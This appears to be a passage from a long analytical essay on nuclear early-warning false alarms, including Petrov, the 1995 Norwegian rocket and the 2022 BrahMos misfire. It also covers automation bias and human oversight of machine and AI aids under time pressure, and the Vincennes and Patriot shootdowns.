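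Podvig also doubts that a different report from Petrov would have started a war. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all stood between him and the political leaders. If the leaders had believed the alarm, their next step would have been a "preliminary command", without which Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders would then normally have waited for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Chatham House likewise describes the preliminary command as the step the alarm could have led to.

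Bruce Blair took the opposite view. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders who had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes "would make a decision to retaliate".

Podvig has the stronger case about procedure, because he can describe the steps, while Blair is predicting how frightened people would act. But Podvig's evidence comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and he acknowledges that hardly any documents about Soviet accidents exist. He also accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning data alone. In an article with Forden and Postol, he once called the incident "all but disastrous", but in his 2025 paper he calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

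Petrov's report alone almost certainly could not have triggered a missile launch. The leaders' response is harder to predict if every command post had endorsed the alarm, though Podvig found no evidence that any post was about to endorse it. It is also unclear how far the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions still applies. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have done this partly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

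### Real objects that resembled an attack

On 3 October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Hart and Goldwater record that this produced a false report of a launch and an impact, and that officers held a threat assessment conference.

A small measuring error can make an orbiting object look like an attacking missile. A radar measures a short stretch of an object's path and calculates the rest. For an object in a circular orbit 150 kilometres up, a speed reading only 0.6 percent too low makes the calculated path meet the ground. If the reading is any lower, the path meets the Earth's surface at two points, which look like a launch point and an impact point.

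Infrared satellites should detect a submarine-launched missile before a radar does, so the lack of a satellite detection could in principle have given officers immediate evidence against the Mount Hebo radar's warning. The senators do not explain why officers still needed the conference or how long identifying the rocket body took.

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its crews. One of them produced "an unusual threat fan", an odd spread of places where it might land. A second sensor could only confirm that the missiles existed. To rule out an attack, officers needed to know where the missiles were going, which becomes clear only after the motors stop and the missiles settle into a predictable path. This alarm also led to a threat assessment conference, and again the senators don't say how long it lasted.

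The launch of a Norwegian research rocket on 25 January 1995 combined several of these difficulties. Much of the common account comes from a *Washington Post* article by David Hoffman, which US Senator Roberts placed in the Congressional Record (*NATO Expansion*, 1998). Scientists launched the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, towards the North Pole to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. PBS Frontline's *a close call* reports that the radar crew watched the object separate into several sections, and that a US Trident missile fired from that area could reach the Russian mainland in ten minutes.

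Norway had sent out a notice in December, but it never reached the radar crews. The notice also gave only a range of dates, 15 January to 10 February, because the launch depended on the weather. The crews' experience was of little help because the 607 research rockets Norway had launched since 1962 were all smaller than this one.

Russia's satellites could not settle the question either. One group watched only the land-based missile fields in the United States, and two other satellites did not cover all of the oceans, so the absence of a plume would have proved little. The radar crew had to keep tracking the rocket until its path ruled out an attack. An officer later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the rocket had been heading towards Spitsbergen, far north of Norway. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts,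 including his. Some put the length of the alarm at a few minutes, and one at about half an hour.

Nikolai Devyanin, who designed the Russian president's nuclear briefcase, said the radar crew could expect a reprimand for sending a panicky false signal. But they also remembered 1987, when a German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty passed this on because he did not want the blame for a disaster. The report was accurate, but the people who received it had less time to work out what the missile was and no better data.

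### How far did the 1995 alert go?

In the common account, the alert activated the briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. PBS Frontline's *russian roulette* quotes Blair's view that there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch, and that the risk would have been higher in a tenser political situation.

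Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin. He writes that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. He also cites evidence he got from Blair in 2014 that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. In an interview with Russia Matters, he said the alarm had probably stopped at the early-warning army's command centre, and rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

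Several people had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was embarrassing the Russian army, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The forces that ran the warning system also wanted to look useful, because the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over parts of it.

Podvig has changed his mind. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, Podvig (2005) thought that the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command, though he noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews. Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces received a signal to increase their readiness.

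The evidence for an alarm at the radar site is good. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said soon afterwards that a duty officer had reported a ballistic missile and that "we all found ourselves under stress". The evidence for the briefcase is weaker because it comes mainly from Yeltsin, who had a motive to exaggerate, and Devyanin, who designed the device but was not one of the three men who carried it. No account describes the leaders sending the preliminary command. If Podvig is right, the risk model by Barrett and colleagues loses its only example of a president weighing a false warning in calm times.

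Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident. When Norway launched another research rocket in January 1999, Russian sensors detected the rocket and the Strategic Missile Forces announced that it was no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*.

### When two sources agree by mistake

Sagan describes one such case in *The Limits of Safety*. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were watching for missiles from Cuba. Just before 9 a.m., they told NORAD that one would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. They had confused a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba with a real satellite that rose above the horizon while the tape was running.

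Other radars that covered the same area were out of operation. The office that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis. NORAD had only a few minutes and no independent source to consult. Its officers learned that the alarm was false when 9.02 passed and nobody reported an explosion.

The tape and the satellite were unrelated, so this was a coincidence and not a common-cause failure. But a real radar echo made a simulated attack more convincing, and the operators had no quick way to tell them apart.

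A shared fault can produce the same false agreement between command posts. Podvig describes a Soviet case from 13 January 1978, when a commander at a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show the system to a visiting Communist Party official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The centres agreed only because they all had the same data. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

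### A real missile with an unknown purpose

At 6.43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over India. According to Pakistan's military, the object turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50. It was an unarmed Indian cruise missile, widely identified as a supersonic BrahMos.

Pakistan's radars correctly tracked a real missile. Another sensor could have confirmed its path, but no sensor could show whether anyone had meant to fire it. Pakistan did not retaliate, and the immediate danger ended when the missile crashed after about seven minutes.

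India took two days to explain what had happened. On 11 March, its defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to an accidental firing. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. In August, India dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. People in India could have answered Pakistan's main question by telephone while the missile was still in the air, or at least soon after it crashed.

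### What reviewers inferred from the situation

When a second sensor gave no clear answer, reviewers asked whether an attack made sense. Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack without warning and a real attack would be much larger. Kimball quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before.

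Podvig thinks that this kind of reasoning made Soviet operations safer in general. Officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss an alarm that came without either. But this reasoning depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a crisis. In September 1983, NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and was planning a nuclear exercise that worried Soviet leaders. Another officer could have taken this tension as a reason to believe the satellite warning.

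A low missile count is useful evidence of a false alarm only if real attacks would usually begin with many missiles. Suppose 90 percent of false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only 5 percent of real attacks would begin with so few. A report of five or fewer then divides the odds of an attack by 18. If half of real attacks would begin with so few, the same report cuts the odds by less than half.

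Military planners consider small opening strikes, and some Russian officers feared one in 1995. According to the accounts that Russia Matters collected, the rocket's path resembled that of a Trident missile on its way to a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could blind the radars before a larger attack. For officers with this in mind, a single missile was more alarming than Petrov's reasoning would suggest. A country with a small arsenal might also have only a few missiles to fire, and an attacker who knew that reviewers dismissed small numbers of missiles could deliberately fire only a few at first.

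Trusting large numbers can mislead too, as the simulated raid of November 1979 had shown.

### Waiting or taking precautions

When a report stays unresolved, a country needs a default rule. It can wait for better evidence or take precautions that it can later undo. The table compares examples of both.

| Response | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for radar, as of 1983 | Soviet leaders lose about 15 of their 30 minutes' warning | No harm |
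| Wait for nuclear explosions | Many missiles and command posts are lost before retaliation | No harm |
| Start bomber engines | More bombers escape | Some disruption, and activity that the other side may notice |
| Send the Soviet preliminary command | A launch order is more likely to get through | Forces become able to carry out a launch order |

A country can risk waiting only if its forces and leaders can survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document with an estimate that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive. The military calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, and considered that enough. The Soviet Union also built backup command posts so that someone would be left to order retaliation.

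Precautions protect forces that can't safely wait. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the head of Strategic Air Command must have the authority to start bomber engines early, and pointed out that senior leaders would still have to make many more decisions before attacking anyone.

The preliminary command was a more serious precaution, even though it did not launch anything. It allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and established that the leaders were gone. A false alarm alone would not have met those conditions, but if an accidental explosion and a communications failure had followed, the reserve post might have mistaken them for an attack.

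A precaution can also create ambiguity for the other side. In 2022, India's officers knew, or could soon find out, that India had launched its missile by accident. If Pakistan had dispersed its own missiles, those officers would have had to judge whether Pakistan was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them, which is how mutual alerting begins.

These trade-offs favour taking some steps while the check is still ambiguous and delaying others. People can take steps that are easy to reverse and hard to mistake for an attack, such as calling in senior officers or checking other sensors. Starting aircraft engines is justified when the aircraft are in danger and a delay would matter. Waiting is safer for any step that makes a launch easier, provided enough forces and commanders would survive an attack. The 1995 rocket was a single object whose path would soon become clear, so there was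 little to gain from doing more than tracking it and looking for the missing notice.

Too much doubt is also a risk. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake. They were right not to obey, but officers who get used to false orders might also hesitate over a genuine one.

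### Procedures that expect a clear answer

Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write checklists for every situation, and whether controllers had enough training to balance a checklist against their own judgment. Hayes raises a similar problem when he calls the 2011 Strategic Command instruction's reliance on "unambiguous" information "likely often misleading if not delusional". Under the instruction, even equipment expected to work less well as a nuclear war goes on must provide such information.

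Hayes quotes the instruction's definitions of reporting errors in theatre warning, which cover false reports, missed missiles, and missiles reported twice or as the wrong type. All of these definitions depend on somebody eventually establishing the truth. They help people correct mistakes afterwards, but they don't help a crew decide what to do while the truth is still unknown.

The script for a crew's first voice report has the same weakness. The crew announces one or more launches, names the nearest country and lists the areas at risk. The quoted script has no place for the crew to say how sure they are, or that another sensor could not yet have detected the missile.

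Hayes's criticism applies less well to strategic warning, where NORAD reports no, medium or high confidence. The instruction also requires the staff of the Missile Warning Center to pass on the worst case and point out information they know to be false. But a confidence level does not show where the doubt comes from. "Medium confidence" could mean that the radars have searched and detected nothing, or that the missiles are still below the radars' horizon. A president who hears only the level can't tell whether waiting two more minutes would help.

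## How well do people check machine indications under time pressure?

Two more minutes help a reviewer if new evidence arrives in that time. Psychologists often model quick decisions as evidence accumulation, in which a person adds up many small, unreliable clues until time runs out.

In a simple version, each minute adds an average of μ units of evidence for the correct answer, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. After T minutes the evidence averages μT, but the noise has grown only to σ√T, because random errors partly cancel out. The person judges correctly if the total is above zero, and the chance of that is

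P(correct) = Φ(k√T)

Here k = μ/σ measures how informative the evidence is. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

With k = 1, a reviewer is right 69 percent of the time after 15 seconds, 84 percent after one minute and 98 percent after four. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the first minute adds 34 percentage points and the next three minutes add 14. If a clearer display doubles k, the reviewer reaches 84 percent in 15 seconds instead of a minute.

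The formula holds only while new evidence keeps arriving. If nothing new arrives between the first minute and the fifth, a reviewer who keeps studying the display is still right only 84 percent of the time. Misleading evidence is worse because it makes k negative. When NORAD's displays showed a simulated attack in 1979, evidence for the wrong answer kept accumulating. With k = −1, a reviewer with no other source would be right only 2 percent of the time after four minutes.

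The model also starts with equal odds of an attack and a false alarm. Real attacks are so rare that even if a reviewer were right 98 percent of the time, most of the attacks they reported would be false alarms.

### Following the machine, or its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that it can persist even when other information contradicts the machine. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

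The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They gave 80 student volunteers a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the instruments and did better. Volunteers with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and followed bad advice that the instruments contradicted.

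The aided student volunteers had accurate instruments, so they did not lack information. A warning officer with both a computer's missile count and direct sensor data is in a similar position. But the volunteers could do the whole task by reading gauges, whereas nobody could pick out missile plumes from raw satellite data fast enough, so the result doesn't mean that warning centres would do better without computers.

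Adding a second person may not help much. If two people each missed 30 percent of faults independently, only 9 percent would get past both. But when Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were just as likely to miss faults that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people who rely on the same computer can be misled by the same error, so their mistakes are not independent. This is a concern for warning conferences, in which several officers may be judging the same processed data.

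Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, where computer displays replace many of the dials. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and it may simply be that careful pilots feel more accountable.

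The pilots were also likely to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Officers who describe years later how they checked an alarm may make the same mistake, and much of the evidence about Soviet false alarms comes from such memories.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security context. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help from a decision aid. They described the aid to some participants as human and to others as AI, and as either highly or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the aid also affected the results.

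A short introduction to AI could therefore leave a crew more trusting of it but no better at spotting its mistakes. The experiment doesn't prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, instead of teaching the same people about AI and testing them again.

### Rare attacks, frequent alarms and long watches

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for tools in noisy pictures cluttered with other objects. Observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did.

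Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a more extreme result from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items to look for. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Observers miss targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing, and more time would not help someone who has already decided to stop. In a later experiment, observers who could correct their last answer caught some of their own misses, so those misses came from haste rather than poor eyesight.

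A missile attack on a nuclear-armed country's homeland would be rarer than anything in these experiments. But in missile warning, unlike baggage screening, computers do most of the searching, and people then judge the events the computers flag. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether officers would notice an alarm. They are more relevant to how soon an officer would stop investigating one after thousands of events that turned out to be harmless.

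Repeated false alarms add to this problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) gives figures from other fields. Computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them, and reported that 83 percent were false. In hospitals, 85 to 99.4 percent of alarms were invalid, and staff became measurably slower to respond to real emergencies.

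These people are partly right to respond less urgently to an alarm that is nearly always false than to one that is usually true. The danger is that they stop checking which kind they have. Harold Brown had the same worry about missile warning in 1980. But we can't use the hospital figures to estimate how large the effect would be at NORAD, because its officers held about twelve routine conferences a day that year, not thousands.

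Long watches make people less alert even without false alarms. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. A longer decision window does not fix this, because the watcher must notice the signal before assessing it.

### Choosing a response in virtual reality

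Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg used a virtual-reality simulation to study the president's task. According to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, the project page of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a participant in a headset plays the president during an apparent missile attack and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt tested Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

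Participants had three options for retaliation. While the research was still under way, Kütt said in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reposted Guardian article, that most people had chosen an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. According to Princeton SGS, the two researchers later concluded that the results of one experiment and two controlled observations cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally in such a crisis.

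Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of their interviews afterwards, so other researchers can check that conclusion.

The simulation shows how people choose a response, not how well they can tell a false alarm from an attack. It also doesn't show whether participants retaliated because of the short deadline or because the aides offered three ways to retaliate. Weiner examined the effect of the options offered in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was on the list. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths chose not to launch.

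The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and others found a related effect in a survey about a war with Iran. Participants could use a nuclear weapon that killed 100,000 civilians, one that killed two million, or not strike. More people chose the smaller weapon when the larger one was also on the list, because it looked better by comparison. That survey was about starting a nuclear war to save American troops, so it can't be used to predict how a president would respond to a missile warning. But both surveys suggest that ten more minutes with the same list of options might not change the choice.

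### Overseeing AI against a deadline

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues reported an experiment with a much shorter deadline. Each of 274 online participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone ran into trouble, an alert sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

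Some participants could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants with one available action chose correctly more often and decided faster than the rest. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly change accuracy or speed.

Participants with only one action left scored better because the AI in the experiment was accurate. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, it always left the correct action available, so these participants could succeed by agreeing with it. The result is therefore weak evidence for leaving overseers almost no choice. If a real system left the correct action available only 90 percent of the time, an overseer who could choose only the one action it left or none could pick the right one at most 90 percent of the time, however well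 he or she understood the situation.

Participants given a single action also felt less responsible for a crash and less knowledgeable about the situation. Across all groups, people refused in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Those with a single action could refuse it, but refusing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a "pseudo-choice". The term could also apply to an officer who may reject a machine's target but has no other way to defend the ship.

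Conklin and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others, who in 2025 followed analysts working with language models in a live computer-security centre. The analysts mainly used the models to make sense of events and gather context, and made the final judgments themselves. Singh and colleagues recommended that the software present evidence instead of conclusions.

Other recent work proposes ways to organise oversight but has not yet measured whether they work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise an error and enough control to correct it. They also distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from slower oversight of the whole system. Under this scheme, a NORAD officer questioning a missile count in June 1980 was doing real-time oversight, while the engineers who later changed the message format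 were doing the slower kind. The engineers had months, which is one reason to fix known faults between alarms rather than rely on people to catch them during an alarm.

Conklin and colleagues propose using a submarine's own data, such as its depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, to estimate how busy the crew is. Software would show fewer low-priority computer-security alerts at busy times. The proposal assumes that this data can predict when people review alerts badly, which they call a hypothesis. They recognise that hiding alerts might teach a crew to approve whatever the software does, so they would regularly send some cases back for human review.

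Pogrebna and Paul, in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, describe a workshop with a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis that included uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Such a workshop can suggest which biases to test, but it is not a controlled experiment.

### Can volunteers stand in for trained crews?

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Real crews should make some errors less often because they know their sensors, practise their procedures and can ask colleagues for help. But they also work long shifts and see far more harmless events than a participant does in an hour, which could make other errors more common.

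Studies of professionals show that training doesn't remove automation bias. The airline pilots made errors of both omission and commission. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong computer recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the computer, while in another study experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Expertise may therefore make people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation but more likely to miss a problem the computer doesn't flag.

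Nobody in these experiments thought that a mistake would kill anyone. Fear could make people check more carefully, but it could also make them less flexible. In laboratory studies, people expecting an electric shock were slower to abandon a choice that had started to go badly.

The volunteers are more like a president than like a warning crew, since a president is unlikely to be a specialist in missile sensors. The policy professionals in Weiner and Kütt's study probably resemble a president's civilian advisers more than flight-simulator students resemble radar operators. The experiments are a good guide to the kinds of mistake crews make, but not to how often a particular crew would make them.

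### Which failures would extra minutes cure?

When an officer makes the wrong call, it may be hard to tell why. The table separates five possible reasons.

| Failure | Example in a warning centre | Would extra minutes cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The decision is due while useful evidence is still arriving | Yes, though each extra minute adds less |
| No independent information | Every display uses data from the same sensor or computer | Only if a separate source can report in that time |
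| Too much trust | An officer accepts the missile count without looking at the direct sensor data | Not unless the officer uses the time to look |
| Too little trust | After many false alarms, an officer dismisses a real attack | Not unless the officer keeps investigating |
| No authority to refuse | An officer doubts the report but has to carry out the next step | Only if someone who can stop it joins in that time |

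The failures can also occur together. Petrov had about ten minutes, but the radars could not yet show whether the attack was real. An officer who trusted the satellites too much might have used the same ten minutes to prepare a more confident report of an attack.

Exercises could help show whether crews misjudge alarms because they have too little time or for some other reason. Suppose one group of crews has two minutes to judge a simulated alarm and another has six, with the same evidence available from the start. If the second group does no better, the crews probably need something other than time. If, in another exercise, accuracy improves only when a radar report arrives in the fourth minute, the problem was missing information.

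### Training and displays

Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes some sense, because a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to question, but nothing prompts that person to check when the machine gives no warning. A crew might need a fixed schedule for comparing sources, so that checking does not depend on an alarm.

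Alberdi (2009) gives another reason not to rely on training alone. People who seem to trust a computer too much may be making mistakes for several reasons, and changes to training and procedures do not address all of them. Kahn and colleagues draw on accidents in cars, airliners and air defence, and also recommend combining training with better design and organisation.

Display changes can target particular failures. Separate labels for each sensor could show an officer that two reports came from the same computer. A message that the radar "cannot yet see" the missiles would be more useful than a blank space, which might look like evidence against an attack. Both changes follow from the probability arithmetic, but crews would still have to test them. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, proposes listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on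 the same page as the president's strike options and in the same format. Weiner's survey supports listing "do not launch", but "pause and verify" is so far only a proposal.

Practice with rare targets can help too. In one set of experiments, researchers inserted known targets into a long search task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mostly for the kind of target they had practised on. If the same holds for warning crews, drills that always simulate a massive raid may do little to prepare them for a single missile on an unusual path.

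## What does the record of air and missile defence show?

Air and missile defence crews have minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire on an aircraft. When they shoot down the wrong one, investigators can compare what the crew believed with what the equipment recorded, and governments have published many of the findings. Unlike the experiments on automation bias, this evidence comes from real combat.

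The record is only a partial guide to nuclear warning. A mistaken nuclear launch could start a war, a far greater harm than the loss of the one aircraft an interceptor usually destroys. A ship's captain or a battery crew can often fire in self-defence without the presidential order that a US nuclear launch requires. Air defence crews see civilian and friendly aircraft every day, but missile warning crews have never seen a nuclear attack. Theatre warning crews tolerate some false reports because they can cancel them, but a crew has only seconds to abort an interceptor after firing it.

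### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. Between seven and eight minutes later, missiles from the US cruiser Vincennes hit it over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them to the crew and controlled the ship's missiles.

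The timeline below comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The altitudes are the ones Aegis recorded.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detected the aircraft, and the crew labelled it "unknown assumed enemy". |
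| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The crew had an airline schedule to check, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew began sending radio warnings. |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | A crew member reported an identification code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announced that it would fire at 20 miles. An officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. |
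| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain, Will Rogers, decided to wait. |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Crew members began reporting that the aircraft was descending. |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into this minute. The missiles hit about 40 seconds later. |

The airliner climbed the whole way, stayed inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. The operator left his query aimed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

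Rogers also took the pilot's silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. But some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian emergency frequency. A busy airline pilot and an attacking fighter pilot would both be silent, so the silence was weak evidence of an attack.

### A descent that nobody's screen showed

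In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, a petty officer reported over the ship's internal network that the aircraft was losing height. Three other crew members supported him, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached this view independently. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, noted that the petty officer's screen would have shown the aircraft climbing.

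Fogarty thought the petty officer might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and that others took it for the altitude, or that the petty officer might have confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously make new data fit. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. That altitude matches the aircraft's recorded height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

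Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude. He relied on an experienced air-warfare officer beside him, who passed on the reports of a descent without looking at his own console. Checking the console would have taken only a moment, so lack of time does not fully explain the mistake.

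The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance. Both supported the decision to fire, given what Rogers had been told. Fogarty agreed, but added that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

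The Vincennes case is therefore a poor example of automation bias, because the machine's altitude data was right and people replaced it with worse information. The equipment still made the mistake easier, and Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. Its captain recalled judging the aircraft harmless because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a pilgrim flight. All three had an easier task, since the aircraft was not heading for their ship, and they gave these accounts after learning what it was. Even so, their accounts suggest people could reach the right answer in the same few minutes.

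The first public account also included the false descent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the airliner was diving, was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and was outside its normal corridor.

### Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, a human operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system can engage without approval while the operator supervises and can intervene. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

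On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as a British Tornado came in to land. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen on the Tornado.

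The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause. The aircraft's IFF equipment had failed, and Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide. According to a copy of the inquiry's summary in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria covered many missiles from around the world instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have, and an aircraft descending to land could meet them.

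The Tornado's crew had no sign that their IFF was not working, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The battery was cut off from other units that might have identified the aircraft, because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal called this "autonomous mode", meaning that the battery was operating alone, not that the computer decided to fire.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher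 fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

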